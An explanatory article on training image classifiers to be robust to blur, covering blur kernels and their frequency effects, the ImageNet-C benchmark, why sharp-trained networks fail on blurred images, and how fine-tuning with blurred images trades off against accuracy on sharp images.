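# Training vision models to be robust to image blur, and what it costs in accuracy on sharp images

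## What is image blur, and how is robustness to it measured?

Image blur is the loss of fine detail when light from neighbouring parts of a scene mixes on a camera's sensor, usually because the lens is out of focus or because the camera or the subject moves during the exposure. A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs something about its content, such as the name of the main object. A model is robust to blur if its answers stay correct on blurry images. Ordinary training seldom makes a model robust to blur, because nearly all the training photographs are sharp. The usual remedy is to add blurry images to the training set, which generally improves accuracy on blurry images but can lower it on sharp ones.

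Training sets contain few blurry images because of how researchers collect them. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out that ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs widely used to train and test vision models, consists of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people tend to upload their better shots. Images from a robot's camera are not selected this way. Here, a "sharp" image is one with no added blur, even if the original photograph was a little soft. Many papers call such images "clean" instead.

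### Blur kernels

Researchers rarely photograph the same scene twice, once in focus and once out of it. They take sharp images and compute blurry versions by convolution. Each pixel of the new image is a weighted average of the pixels around the same position in the old one, and a small grid of numbers, the blur kernel, holds the weights. With x for the sharp image and k for the kernel,

(k∗x)(i, j) = Σ k(a, b) · x(i − a, j − b),

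where the sum runs over all cells (a, b) of the kernel. The weights add up to one, so the overall brightness does not change. A 3×3 kernel with 1/9 in every cell replaces each pixel by the mean of itself and its eight neighbours. An even patch of sky comes out as it went in, but a white line one pixel wide on a black ground turns into a grey band three pixels wide and a third as bright.

The shape of the kernel depends on the cause of the blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into the shape of its aperture, so simulated defocus blur uses a disk, with equal weights inside a radius r and zero outside. A disk of radius 4 averages 49 pixels. When the subject moves steadily during the exposure, the kernel is a line one pixel wide. Vasiljevic and colleagues used horizontal and vertical lines 4 and 8 pixels long. They also simulated the less regular path of a shaking hand, using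 smooth random curves through six control points on a 15×15 grid. The weight varied along each curve, and the resulting kernels were 17×17 pixels.

The Gaussian kernel is bell-shaped:

G(a, b) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(a² + b²) / 2σ²).

Gaussian blur is convenient for experiments because it can be described by a single number, its width σ in pixels. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, also preferred it because they wanted to imitate the blur of the human eye, and a plain disk leaves out contributions such as chromatic aberration.

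All of these kernels act identically over the whole image, whereas real blur often varies from one part of a photograph to another. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, which includes two blurs that also cannot be described by a single kernel. Glass blur imitates a frosted window. The library YAMLE, which adapts the original ImageNet-C code, produces it by blurring the image slightly with a Gaussian, swapping pixels with randomly chosen near neighbours, and blurring again. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving rapidly towards an object. YAMLE averages the image with a series of enlarged copies, the largest about 10% bigger at the mildest setting and about 30% at the strongest, so the centre stays nearly sharp while the edges smear outwards.

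### What blur removes

Mathematically, an image is a sum of striped wave patterns, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency f is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel, or per image. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold switch between light and dark at every pixel. Their frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 112 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide (a common input size for vision models).

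Convolution multiplies the amplitude of each of these waves by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency. For the Gaussian kernel, this factor is the kernel's Fourier transform, exp(−2π²σ²f²), as given in *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio*, a 2025 paper on electron microscopy. The factor is one at f = 0 and falls towards zero as f grows, so the blur acts as a low-pass filter, preserving coarse structure and suppressing fine detail.

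To find where the amplitude drops to half, set the factor equal to 1/2. Then 2π²σ²f² = ln 2, and

f = √(ln 2 / 2) / (πσ) ≈ 0.187 / σ cycles per pixel.

Multiplying by 224 gives the figure in cycles per image.

| σ (pixels) | Amplitude halves at (cycles per pixel) | The same, in cycles per 224-pixel image | Width of a shrunken image with similar detail (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 42 | 117 |
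| 2 | 0.094 | 21 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 10 | 29 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 5 | 15 |

Above the frequency at which blur halves the amplitude, the amplitude falls quickly because the exponent depends on the square of the frequency. At twice that frequency, a sixteenth of the amplitude is left, and at three times, about one part in 500. Jang and Tong put the halfway point of their widest kernel (σ = 8) at 6 cycles per image, slightly above the 5.2 that the formula gives.

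The last column of the table is based on *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur* (2025), which compares blurring an image with shrinking it. In the paper's simplified calculation, a Gaussian blur of width σ corresponds to shrinking the image by a factor of about 1.91σ, and its measurements on several image sets also give a factor near 2σ. By that estimate, a photograph 224 pixels across blurred with σ = 8 has roughly as much detail as a thumbnail 15 pixels across.

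Coarse structure carries a large part of what makes a picture recognisable. In natural images, the power of a wave falls off roughly with the square of its frequency, and *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) uses this to explain why people can still recognise objects after some kinds of frequency filtering. Jang and Tong report that even a blur of σ = 8 impairs human recognition without abolishing it. So a wrong answer on a blurry image does not by itself prove that the image lacked the information needed for a right one.

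The other kernels are also low-pass filters. A disk of radius r halves the amplitude at about 0.35/r cycles per pixel, so it is roughly as severe as a Gaussian with σ = r/2. It also removes certain frequencies completely, the lowest at about 0.61/r, and just above that frequency some detail returns with light and dark reversed. A line kernel blurs in only one direction. Horizontal motion over 8 pixels erases vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels but leaves horizontal stripes unchanged.

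### Why a blur width needs an image size

A blur's σ in pixels is hard to interpret without the image size, because enlarging a blurry image enlarges its blur by the same factor. For example, σ = 4 on an image 224 pixels wide removes the same detail as σ = 8 on the same image at 448 pixels. It is therefore more useful to report the ratio of σ to the image width, or equivalently the halfway frequency in cycles per image.

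Vasiljevic and colleagues dealt with this by resizing every image so that its shorter side measured 384 pixels, blurring it, and then rescaling it for the network. Their disk of radius 8 had an effective radius of about 5.3 pixels when the network received the image at a scale of 256, and about 10.7 at a scale of 512, so two accuracy figures for "radius 8" from that paper can refer to quite different amounts of blur at the network's input.

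The problem is worse between data sets. For large images, the YAMLE code sets the five strengths of Gaussian blur at σ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. For 32-pixel images, which are common in small-scale research, it uses 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, so σ = 1 is the mildest blur for large images and the most severe for small ones. The most severe blurs for the two sizes are similar when measured in cycles per image. Amplitude halves at 7 cycles for σ = 6 on a 224-pixel image and at 6 cycles for σ = 1 on a 32-pixel image. Where the physical size of a pixel is known, cycles per unit of length are better still. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, a study of mammograms, gives its blur in cycles per millimetre of breast, because a pixel does not cover the same length in every image.

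### Accuracy and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence on blur concerns classification, in which the model chooses one label from a fixed list, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice is right. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five the model rates most likely. It is never lower than top-1 accuracy and is usually much higher, so a five-point loss on one measure is not equivalent to a five-point loss on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a top-1 accuracy of about 76% on sharp ImageNet images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that is a standard point of comparison. Vasiljevic and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of about 93% for a network of the same family.

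Clean accuracy is accuracy on sharp test images. Accuracy under blur is accuracy on the same images after blurring with a particular kernel at a particular strength. Kernels of similar spread can give similar results even when their shapes differ. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained only on sharp images, at a scale of 256. Its top-5 accuracy was 61.0% under a disk of radius 8 and 62.4% under a Gaussian with σ = 4, roughly as expected from the half-radius rule.

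However, a single kernel is a narrow test. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed measuring corruption robustness, the probability of a correct answer averaged over many image defects, each weighted by how often it occurs. This average-case measure differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change an attacker could devise against a given model.

ImageNet-C approximates that average with 15 synthetic corruptions, each applied to ImageNet's validation images at five severities, for a total of 75 test conditions. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. The blur group contains defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. In the YAMLE version of the code, defocus blur uses disks of radius 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the five severities, and motion blur uses a line at a random angle with weights that fade towards its ends.

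Gaussian blur is not one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide it as one of four extras, with speckle noise, spatter and colour saturation, for researchers to use while developing a method. Some papers include the extras in the test, which is why Jang and Tong count 19 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is, and they ask researchers who do so to declare it. Training on Gaussian blur technically follows that rule, but the disks the benchmark uses for defocus blur correspond to Gaussians with σ of about 1.5 to 5. A good score on defocus blur after Gaussian training is therefore weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

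To condense the 75 error rates into one number, the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Let E(c, s) be the model's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) the error of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5)],

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually times 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 in the original paper, with 75 for defocus, 89 for glass, 78 for motion and 80 for zoom blur. The 75 means that it made three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on defocused images; it does not mean that it got 75% of them wrong.

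Only 4 of the 15 terms in the mCE measure blur, so a method that cut all four blur errors by 15 points and changed nothing else would lower the mCE by just 4 points. A model that improves on sharp images will also usually improve on corrupted ones, so the mCE can fall even if corruption lowers the model's accuracy by as much as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on sharp images from every term in the numerator and denominator. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for the benchmark, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

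### Robustness to blur as a training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the output f(x) for an image x fits the correct label y; in classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training for robustness to blur adds a second term:

(1 − p) · E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + p · E[ℓ(f(k∗x), y)].

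Here E is the average over the training images, p is the share of images that are blurred, and k is a kernel drawn at random from a chosen set. For each image, the training program draws a kernel and applies the blur with probability p, leaving the label unchanged. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary training, and p = 1 gives training on blurred images only.

The set of kernels matters as much as p. Jang and Tong trained networks on two mixtures of sharp and blurred images. They derived the weaker one from measurements of defocus during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. In that mixture, 69.4% of the images were sharp, so p was about 0.31, and most of the blurred images had σ = 1. Only 2.8% of all images had σ of 3 or more. In the stronger mixture, σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 were equally frequent, so p was 0.8 and a fifth of all images had σ = 8. Vasiljevic and colleagues also used p = 0.8 in one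 of their mixtures, which had equal parts of sharp images and images blurred with disks of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8.

Both terms depend on the same weights. If some setting of the weights minimizes both terms at once, there is no trade-off, and any p strictly between 0 and 1 will do. Otherwise, p determines the balance between the loss on blurred images and the loss on sharp ones. At the exact minimum of the objective, raising p can never increase the loss on blurred images or reduce the loss on sharp ones.

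This conflict is not inevitable. A large enough network could in principle detect whether an image is blurry and process it accordingly, though real networks have limited capacity and training time. The trade-off is the clean accuracy that a model loses relative to the same network trained equally long on sharp images alone. It does not include the gap between a model's accuracy on sharp and blurred images, since blur destroys some information that no training can restore. The drop in clean accuracy has to be measured, because the rule about p holds for the training loss and not for accuracy on new images. Blurred copies may even improve that accuracy by adding variety to the training set.

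## Why do models trained on sharp images fail on blurred ones?

Dodge and Karam (2016) made the first large-scale measurements of this failure in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on 10,000 of its validation images, ten from each class. They applied Gaussian blur with σ from 1 to 9 pixels and, for comparison, also added noise, lowered the contrast and compressed the files. All four networks lost much of their accuracy at moderate blur. In one example, a blur of σ = 2 changed a network's answer from "Persian cat" to "toy poodle". JPEG compression, by contrast, did little harm until the quality setting fell below about 10 out of 100.

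Dodge and Karam published their results as curves, so the table uses exact figures from Vasiljevic and colleagues. It gives the top-5 accuracy of their VGG-16 trained on sharp images. As before, the blur widths apply to the image before it is rescaled for the network, and the scale is the length of the image's shorter side after rescaling.

| Test images | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
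| Sharp | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Disk, radius 2 | 74.8% | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Horizontal line, length 8 | 70.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Camera shake | 58.9% | 69.0% | 44.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

At scale 256, blurring with a disk of radius 2 lowers accuracy by less than three points, and a disk of radius 8 lowers it by thirty. Under the widest Gaussian blur, the error rate rises from one in eleven to about five in six. Random guessing would score 0.5%, so the model still recognizes some images even then. Blurring along a horizontal line of 8 pixels lowers accuracy nearly as much as a disk of radius 4, although it leaves vertical detail intact. A ResNet did only slightly better than VGG-16: its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 66.1% under the disk of radius 8.

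The network also became less confident on blurred images. A classifier outputs a probability p for each class, and the entropy −Σ p ln p measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally. Vasiljevic and colleagues found an average entropy of 1.18 on sharp images, 2.61 under a disk blur of radius 4 and 3.80 under a disk blur of radius 8. The first figure is close to the entropy of an even choice among three classes, and the last is close to that of an even choice among 45. The cross-entropy, which is the average loss on the correct labels, rose by nearly the same amount, from 1.21 to 3.87. It would have risen much further than the entropy if the network had stayed confident while making more errors. A system built on such a network could therefore ask for another photograph when confidence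 is low.

### Three possible causes

Vasiljevic and colleagues considered three explanations. Blur may destroy the information needed for a correct answer. The information may survive, but the network's architecture (how its layers are arranged) may be unable to use it. Or the architecture may be adequate, but the weights may be wrong for blurred images because the network wasn't trained on any.

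Fine-tuning the same VGG-16 on a mixture of sharp and blurred images raised its accuracy under disk blur of radius 8 from 61% to 87% after only three passes through the training set. The architecture had not changed, so it cannot have been the main obstacle. The test images had not changed either, so they must still have contained enough information to classify 87% of them correctly. Most of the loss therefore came from the model's weights, and thus from the images it was originally trained on.

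The table contains further evidence against missing information as the explanation. Under the Gaussian with σ = 8, accuracy rises from 17.4% at scale 256 to 30.2% at scale 128, even though the weights are the same and shrinking a picture cannot add information. Shrinking also makes objects smaller than they were in training, and accuracy on sharp images drops by 15 points. But it halves the width of the blur in pixels, so the remaining detail varies more quickly from pixel to pixel, as detail does in sharp photographs, and the network can make more use of it. Enlarging the picture to scale 512 has the opposite effect and lowers accuracy to 3.4%.

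Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried deblurring a subset of the validation images before passing them to the original, sharp-trained network. They gave the deblurring program the exact blur kernel, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 87.0%, compared with 90.6% on the sharp originals. The program used general information about what image patches look like, but everything specific to a picture had to come from its blurred version. The test was easier than real use, because a real system would have to estimate the kernel and the simulated blur contained no sensor noise. Deblurring also took about four minutes per image. Still, the result shows that the sharp-trained network could classify most of these pictures once their detail was restored.

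Filters for coarse patterns in the first layer are evidently not enough to make a network robust to blur if the later layers make little use of them. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, tested a network whose first layer was a fixed bank of filters modelled on the visual cortex, covering low to high spatial frequencies. Its results on blurred images closely resembled those of an ordinary AlexNet, whether the networks were trained on sharp images alone or with blur. This counts against the more specific architectural explanation that networks fail on blurred images because their first layer lacks coarse filters.

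Some of the loss may be due to missing information. After fine-tuning, VGG-16 remained about three and a half points less accurate under the disk of radius 8 than on sharp images, though the experiment cannot show whether longer training would have closed this gap. Blur weakens fine detail, and rounding can then erase it. Image files store brightness in 256 steps, so a wave that blur has reduced to a five-hundredth of its strength largely disappears. The Gaussian with σ = 8 must lose more information than the disk. By the shrinking rule given earlier, it leaves about as much detail as a picture 25 pixels across, compared with about 50 for the disk of radius 8. Vasiljevic and colleagues did not report a fine-tuned result for this Gaussian.

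How much the missing information matters depends on the task. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a model has to find the outlines of objects as well as identify the objects. The usual score, mean intersection over union, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over the classes. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested a segmentation network based on VGG-16. Its score fell from 70.0% on sharp images to 23.1% under the disk of radius 8. For pixels within four pixels of an object's edge, it fell from 55.5% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning with blur raised the overall score on blurred images to 43.0%, still 25 points below the fine-tuned network's score on sharp images. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the larger remaining gap to the task itself, since blur mixes the colours on either side of an edge and makes the edge harder to place.

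### How sharp photographs lead to reliance on fine detail

Dodge and Karam already suspected that the networks were looking for particular textures, which blur removes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a more general argument about spatial frequency. They split an image x into two parts,

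x = x_low + x_high,

where x_low contains all waves with a frequency of at most r cycles per image and x_high contains the rest. A person labels the image mainly from x_low, but training minimizes the loss on the whole of x. If x_high is also correlated with the label, using it lowers the loss. This is different from memorizing accidents of the training set, because the correlation can hold in new photographs too. It can therefore raise accuracy on an ordinary test set, where the images are just as sharp. Without blurred training images, nothing penalizes a network whose answer changes when fine detail disappears.

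A made-up classifier shows how this can produce wrong answers. Let c be 1 if an image contains a cat-shaped outline and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if it contains fur texture and 0 if not. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when

c + 3t − 2 > 0.

A sharp photograph of a cat gets 1 point for its outline and 3 for its fur texture, minus 2, for a score of 2, and the classifier correctly labels it a cat. Blur removes the texture but leaves the outline, so the score falls to 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and the classifier rejects the cat because its fur is missing. The rule 2c − 1 > 0, where c is 1 if the outline is present and 0 if it isn't, would get both versions right, but it would also accept a stone statue of a cat, which the original rule correctly rejects. Training on sharp images favors the original rule because it uses texture to exclude such statues, and the training set has no blurred cats to penalize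 its errors on them.

Wang and colleagues found real cases of this kind with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images in ten classes. They show eight test images, split at r = 12, that the network classified correctly from the full image and from x_high alone, but incorrectly from x_low. To a person, x_low looks almost the same as the original, while x_high is barely visible. The eight images are selected examples, so they don't show how common such cases are.

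In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the network instead of the images. They smoothed the filters in the first layer of a trained network by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of the sum of its neighbours. A smooth filter responds less to high frequencies. Without retraining, accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 85.6% to 81.5% at ρ = 0.1 and to 63.1% at ρ = 1. This suggests that the network depended on fine detail, but the smoothing also changes the overall strength of the filters, which could account for some of the drop.

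However, such networks use much more than the high frequencies. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low-frequency part (x_low) or the high-frequency part (x_high) of each image and tested them on complete images. Training on x_low gave 61.7% accuracy at a cutoff of r = 4 and 77.1% at r = 16. Training on x_high gave 20.0% at r = 4 and between 9% and 13% at higher cutoffs, where guessing would give 10%. The networks trained on x_high had fitted their training images almost perfectly, so they had found patterns that separated those images, but these patterns were of little use on complete images. Part of the low accuracy must come from the mismatch between training and test images, which is the same kind of problem that models trained on sharp images face on blurred ones.

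Training also tends to favour coarse structure early on. After one pass through the data in ordinary training on full images, the network could already classify about 40% of the training images from their r = 4 versions. Wang and colleagues propose that training first picks up the low frequencies, because they predict the label most reliably, and then adds the high frequencies to reduce the remaining errors. Fine detail has a much smaller amplitude than coarse structure, but they hypothesize that it gains influence through batch normalization, which rescales the signals within a network and may bring the two to comparable strength. In their tests, batch normalization increased the network's use of both.

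The same pattern appears in object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them. Wang and colleagues took a detector trained on the COCO image set and removed fine detail, the frequencies above r = 128, from the test images. The detector's mean average precision, a standard score for both tasks, fell from 35.6% to 27.5%. With only the high frequencies left, it was 10.7%. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, the detector recognized some objects better without the fine detail. Fine detail evidently helps a detector on average but can mislead it on some objects.

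In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) search individual ImageNet classes for frequency shortcuts, which they define as small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognize a class. The search divides the spectrum into patches and measures the model's loss on images filtered to keep random combinations of 60% of the patches. The combinations with the lowest loss go on to the next stage, which uses smaller patches. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum is left for each class. A class counts as subject to a shortcut if the model still recognizes it from that 5% at a rate above a chosen threshold.

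The search found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers, a newer type of network that compares patches across the whole image. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. Models that used them performed well on unfamiliar test sets where textures were mostly intact, and worse on sketches, cartoons and other renditions. This fits the account above, in which relying on texture becomes a problem when the test images lack it. But these shortcuts can include low frequencies as well as high ones, so the result supports the general mechanism but does not directly show that lost shortcuts cause the errors under blur.

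### Spatial frequencies inside the network

If networks rely on fine detail because their training images are sharp, adding blurred images should shift them towards coarser patterns. Jang and Tong tested this in eight convolutional architectures, training each from scratch separately on sharp images, their weak blur mixture and their strong blur mixture. They showed the trained networks striped gratings at 25 spatial frequencies, from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image, in 15 orientations and four stripe positions. For each channel (the set of responses that one filter produces across the image), they averaged the responses over orientations and positions and recorded the frequency with the strongest response.

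The frequency to which channels responded most strongly, their preferred frequency, was highest in the sharp-trained networks, lower in the weak-blur networks and lowest in the strong-blur networks. Jang and Tong also measured bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which a channel responds strongly, relative to its preferred frequency. Blur training increased this relative bandwidth in most networks, especially in the middle layers. A channel with a wide bandwidth can still respond when blur has removed the upper part of its range.

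The comparison is strong in that the training images differed only in their blur and the result held across architectures. However, gratings are very different from photographs, and the grating that a channel responds to most strongly does not show how much the channel contributes to the final answer. Jang and Tong addressed this second problem with relevance maps, which trace a network's score for a class back to the pixels that produced it. They used images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle filled with clock texture. In a sharp-trained VGG-19, the relevant pixels formed small patches scattered over the texture. After strong blur training, they were concentrated on coherent parts of the object, such as the bottle cap. The paper shows two such images, which illustrate the shift but cannot measure it. Counts of how often networks classify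 images by shape or by texture are better evidence.

They also compared the networks with brain scans of ten people viewing ordinary images of objects and versions with either the fine or the coarse detail removed. When only fine detail was left, different objects produced responses in people's early visual areas that were hard to tell apart. Sharp-trained networks separated the same images very well, while the responses of blur-trained networks overlapped more and were closer to the human ones.

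Training on sharp images shifts some networks towards high frequencies more than others. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, trained AlexNet first on heavily blurred images (σ = 8) and then on progressively sharper ones. They trained one version to identify 395 celebrities from their faces and another to classify the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. The object network's preferred frequencies rose with each step towards sharper images, and by the end it was no longer robust to blur. The face network stayed tuned to low frequencies and remained robust.

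One proposed explanation is that the object network loses its robustness to blur when trained on sharp images because the best accuracy on objects requires fine detail, so the network gains much by changing its weights once that detail is available. The face network gains less because coarse structure is enough to distinguish faces well. The object network still lost its robustness when its images were adjusted to have the same power spectrum as the face images, which suggests that the balance of frequencies in the photographs is not the cause. It also lost its robustness when the task was to tell apart dog breeds or kinds of bird, or only to separate animate from inanimate things. The failure under blur therefore depends on the task as well as on the sharpness of the training images.

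### How responses to sharp and blurred copies diverge

A more direct approach is to give a network a sharp image and a blurred copy and compare the responses layer by layer. Dodge and Karam did this informally for the Persian cat. Blur changed the responses of VGG-16's first convolutional layer only slightly, but it changed those of the last convolutional layer a lot. They concluded that small early differences grow as they pass through the network.

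Vasiljevic and colleagues made a similar comparison at VGG-16's five pooling layers, which condense the responses of the layers before them. At each position, they compared a sharp image with a copy blurred with a disk of radius 8, and counted the channels that were active for one and zero for the other. In the network trained on sharp images, the patterns of active channels differed at all five layers. In the network fine-tuned with blur, they still differed at the early layers but were similar at the fifth and, to a lesser extent, the fourth.

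The two papers' findings about the early layers of the sharp-trained network seem to conflict. This may be because they measure change differently. A channel that drops from a barely positive response to zero counts as a full change in one measure and as almost none in the other. Both papers also rely on a single example image. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning affected mainly the late layers. Early layers may respond to areas too small to reveal whether an image is blurred, or matching responses may be easier to produce at the level of whole objects.

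Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet on a version of ImageNet reduced to 16 broad classes, once on sharp images only and once with half of the images in each batch blurred at σ = 4. For each of 1,600 test images, they computed the correlation between a layer's responses to the sharp and blurred copies, then averaged the results. A correlation of one would mean that blur did not change the pattern of responses.

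In the first layer, the average correlation between responses to the sharp and blurred copies of an image was 0.76 for the sharp-trained network and 0.84 for the network with mixed training. The correlation gradually fell through the following convolutional layers in the sharp-trained network but stayed high after mixed training. These values are meaningful because two different images, even of the same class, had a correlation close to zero in those layers. Yoshihara and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the sharp-trained layers extract fine features present only in the sharp copy. In the last layers, which combine the features into a decision, the correlations rose in both networks but remained higher after mixed training.

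The small difference in the first layer indicates that mixed training makes the initial filters somewhat coarser. Coarser initial filters cannot explain the whole effect, because the network with the fixed first layer behaved similarly. Its first-layer correlation was, by design, the same with and without blur training, but mixed training still raised the correlation in later layers. With 1,000 classes instead of 16, the first-layer correlations were lower, at 0.65 for sharp training and 0.69 for mixed. The filters in those networks responded more strongly to finer patterns, perhaps because telling apart many similar classes requires more detail.

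In two-dimensional plots of responses from the deeper layers of the network trained on sharp images, sharp images clustered by class, while their blurred copies were scattered elsewhere. With training on both kinds of image, sharp and blurred images of the same class fell into the same clusters.

### Does the network learn about blur in general?

These results don't show what a network learns from blurred training images. It might learn features that work for both sharp and blurred images, or it might in effect contain two separate networks, one for each kind. High correlations between the sharp and blurred copies favour shared features. Yoshihara and colleagues also tested this with classification. They trained the 16-class AlexNet on sharp images of every class but left out the blurred images of some classes. If the features were fully general, the network should recognize blurred images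 of those classes too.

| Classes without blurred training images | Accuracy on blurred images of those classes | Accuracy on blurred images of the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

When one class was left out of the blurred training images, accuracy on it was three times the 0.0625 expected from guessing, but far below the accuracy on the other classes. When half of the classes were left out, accuracy on them was no better than chance. The reverse experiment, in which some classes had blurred images but no sharp ones, gave similar results, with an accuracy of 0.15 for one left-out class and 0.03 for eight.

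Yoshihara and colleagues interpret this as partial transfer. When they left out one class, the correlation between its sharp and blurred copies remained almost as high as for the other classes. Most errors were blurred trucks the network classified as cars, so it had at least placed them near a similar class. When they left out eight classes, the correlation for those classes dropped clearly in the middle and upper layers.

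The test may also understate how general the features are. In the half-and-half experiment, blurred training images never came from the eight omitted classes, so a network could reduce its training loss by ruling those classes out whenever an image was blurry. That would push accuracy on blurred images of those classes to chance or below, even if the features transferred well. The result for a single class is open to the same objection, and it depends heavily on which class the researchers omitted. The low figures are still a practical reason not to blur only some of the classes in a training set.

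Mixed training made the network better at using coarse structure, but it did not teach it to connect an object's coarse appearance with its fine detail. A sharp image contains all of the coarse structure in its blurred copy, so a network can respond similarly to both by giving more weight to that structure. Yoshihara and colleagues also compared responses to a strongly blurred image and to a version containing only a band of fine detail, which have very little structure in common. In the convolutional layers, the correlation between these responses was low even when both images came from the same photograph, and mixed training raised it only slightly. In the final output, the average correlation between coarse and fine images of the same class stayed below 0.3.

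## How much does adding blurred images to training help?

Training on blurred images can recover most of the accuracy that a model loses under blur. In the earlier VGG-16 experiment, three passes through a mixture of sharp and blurred images recovered 87% of the accuracy lost under heavy defocus. Other experiments recovered less, partly because they used fewer images or changed only some of the network's layers.

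### How blur augmentation works

Blur augmentation means blurring some training images at random while keeping their labels. The training program makes the blurred images as it goes, so nobody has to store them. Each time it loads a photograph, it does the following:

1. It resizes the photograph to a standard size.
2. It draws a blur kernel at random from a chosen set, or draws "no blur".
3. It convolves the image with the kernel, if there is one.
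4. It cuts out a square of the size that the network accepts, often 224×224 pixels.
5. It feeds the square to the network, compares the output with the photograph's original label, and adjusts the weights.

The program randomly picks a blur option for each photograph on every pass through the training set, so the same photograph may be sharp on one pass and blurred on the next. With five equally likely options, including "no blur", a photograph has a 49% chance of appearing sharp at least once in three passes (1 − 0.8³).

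Resizing comes first because the effect of a blur width depends on the size of the image. For training, Vasiljevic and colleagues scaled the shorter side to 356, 384 or 410 pixels to vary the size of objects. They always shrank the blurred image by a third, so the kernel kept the same width at the network's input. The order of blurring and resizing seems to matter little if the blur strength is converted to a common scale. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compares blur before and after resizing on 40-pixel-wide images of single cells and reports only modest differences in accuracy.

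Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, cropped images before blurring them, so the kernel had no real pixels to average beyond the edge of the crop. They blurred half of the images in each batch, the group of images that the program processes before it adjusts the weights, and drew σ uniformly from 0 to 10.

Keeping an image's original label after blurring it assumes that the object is still recognizable. If the blur removes everything that identifies the object, the network can only lower its loss on that image by guessing well or memorizing it.

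### Fine-tuning on defocused images

Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated their three-pass fine-tuning of the sharp-trained VGG-16 with several sets of disk kernels, making smaller adjustments to the weights in the last pass. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256.

| Images used in fine-tuning | Sharp test images | Disk, radius 4 | Disk, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.88% | 81.48% | 60.97% |
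| Sharp and radius 4 | 91.36% | 89.84% | 66.90% |
| Sharp and radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.59% | 89.44% | 87.01% |
| Sharp and radius 8 | 91.03% | 85.39% | 87.88% |
| Radius 8 only | 16.10% | 67.03% | 88.43% |

Training on the even mixture of sharp images and four blur radii raised accuracy at radius 8 by 26 points and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 0.29 points. The training set has to include blur about as strong as the blur expected in use. Fine-tuning with radius 4 alone raised accuracy at radius 8 by only six points. Fine-tuning with radius 8 alongside sharp images worked well for both, but accuracy at radius 4 was four points lower than with the full mixture.

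The last row shows why the training set still needs sharp images. Compared with training on a mixture of sharp images and images blurred with radius 8, blurring every image with radius 8 raised accuracy on that blur by half a point but lowered accuracy on sharp images by 75 points. Even at radius 4, the resulting network did worse than the original, which had no blur training. Such a network would make sense only for a camera whose blur is always the same.

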